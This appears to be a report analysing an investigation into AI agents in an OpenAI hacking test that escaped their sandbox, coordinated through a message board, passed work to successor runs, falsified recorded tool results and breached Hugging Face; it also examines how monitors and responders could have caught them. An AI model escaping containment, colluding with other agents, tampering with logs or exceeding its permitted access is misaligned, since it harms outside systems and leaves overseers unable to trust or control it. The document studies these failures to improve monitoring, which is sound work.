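This is a case where splitting the pool into subgroups would have helped. Suppose a subgroup contains a fraction g of the pool and a fraction c of the misbehaving agents, and the monitor normally flags all kinds of agent at the same rate. Measured in standard deviations, the rise in the subgroup's flag count is c/√g times the rise in the whole pool's count. If misbehaving agents divided between solved and unsolved tasks in the same way as the tasks on the board, the factor is

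0.93/√0.22 ≈ 2.

In a pool of 30,000 agents with a 0.5% flag rate, about 37 extra flagged agents would bring a chart of the whole pool to its three-sigma limit. A chart of the unsolved tasks alone would reach its limit with about 19. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents were posting on it, so either chart could have raised an alarm that evening if a monitor had flagged most of them.

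The split would also have suggested a cause. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw, according to Wijk and colleagues. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for other ways to score, which led them to Artifactory and the board. An operator who saw the flags concentrated in unsolved tasks could have withdrawn those tasks or given agents a way to report that a task was impossible. OpenAI had the data for this split because it already knew which tasks its models had failed. But not every unsolved task is impossible, and withdrawing all 198 unsolved tasks would have removed the ones most useful for measuring a stronger model.

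Agents that OpenAI gave larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and use the board. An agent that runs longer has more time to get stuck and more chances to come across other agents' messages. A chart that combined all budgets would therefore have mixed groups with very different risks.

### Work that outlasted the agents

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841's first message, another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget joined the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings so that it could take over the research.

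The successor then organized much of the work on the board. While active, it sent about 10% of the assignments agents gave one another. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

A monitor that scored each run separately would have missed this continuity, but the two runs' shared task number, one of the links described earlier, would have been enough to connect them.

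The activity also continued after many agents on the board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at once at about 01:30 on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these runs, but don't know which one. Activity fell considerably, but some agents kept going until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

Changing the model didn't end the incident either. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI later disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

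### What it took to read the individual records

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million message board entries, most of which were fragments of files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Their AI analysis used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

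That is about $300 per transcript. At the same price, reading every run in the earlier pool of 960,000 runs a day would cost nearly $300 million a day. The comparison is rough, because these transcripts were unusually long and the credits also covered the board's messages. Still, a company could afford an investigation this thorough for only a small selection of runs.

OpenAI selected the transcripts using searches that depended on knowing what had happened. It found the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, and a later set of 1,196 by searching for the board's location in Artifactory. The June 27 responders knew that agents were using a message board, so they could probably have run a similar search for the earlier board.

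Reading the messages showed why the agents attacked and whether they gained from it, which no message count could show. The technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the string they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. These agents could have submitted the string at any time and passed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

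### Limits of the investigation

The transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents that wanted to mislead the scorer had falsified some of the recorded tool results in about 7% of them. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler cases. According to the technical report, none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different runs or different logs.

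Some records were also missing. To estimate how many, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that their dataset included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant board activity. But most transcripts had small gaps, so the dataset contained only a little over 90% of the activity itself.

The investigators also had to rely heavily on analysis by copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The copies produced well over a thousand pages. They made errors that took the investigators some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators didn't catch the copies lying but aren't confident that they would have. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

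OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of who received each alarm and what they decided comes from OpenAI alone.

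### Replaying the incident with newer monitors

In August, OpenAI claimed that its newer monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring system running. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation.

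The result depends on which event counts as the escape. In the technical report's timeline, agents reached the internet just after midnight on July 8, about 76 hours before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. A 30-hour lead better fits the night of July 9, when an agent broke out of its virtual machine and then got past the network controls. If OpenAI meant the later event, the replay doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the first two days of internet access.

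OpenAI had also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behaviour. If the replay included those improvements, it tested the monitors on an incident that had been used to improve them. The September case, in which monitors caught a training run's escape within 15 minutes, is better evidence because it was a new event.

The incident was also an easy test in one respect, because so many agents took part. If a monitor recognizes only 5% of misbehaving agents, and its misses are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of the first 53 is

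1 − 0.95⁵³ ≈ 93%.

Its chance of catching a single agent acting alone would still be 5%, so a successful replay gives little information about how the monitors would handle one bad instance. OpenAI also has not published how many false alarms the same settings would produce on ordinary tests.

### Whether detection or response failed

Before July 7, OpenAI's main failure was in how it responded to the warning signs. An internal team had seen the behaviour in May, a security tool had detected it in June, and the June responders had understood much of what they found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but the company's post from the same day says they "should" have.

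Stopping the test on June 27 might not have prevented the attack, which came from agents that OpenAI launched ten days later. Someone would also have had to read the agents' transcripts after the stop, or keep similar tests paused until monitors were running on them. The July 5 response paused some tests, but they resumed after two days because the main concern had been the known weaknesses in the server.

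Detection also failed. For 12 days, from July 7 to July 19, no alarm from OpenAI's systems led staff to the attack, and the alert that finally did was about a different target. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company would probably have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of its server. The critical commentary on OpenAI's postmortem argues that reasonable monitoring, including checks OpenAI already uses for its customers' traffic, would have caught the attack. OpenAI's early experiments support this. Its "auto-review" model, which examines risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was tested on.

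OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied to the July 19 alert and someone had responded at once, the tests would have stopped by about 12:33, two hours before agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests by agent type or task, so that responders don't have to identify every agent first.

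The 30-minute rule fits the June 27 alert less well, because responders knew the alert was real but didn't consider the behaviour a reason to stop a hacking test. For such cases, OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate in any test. The list includes unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary, and the June 27 responders had found agents doing both.
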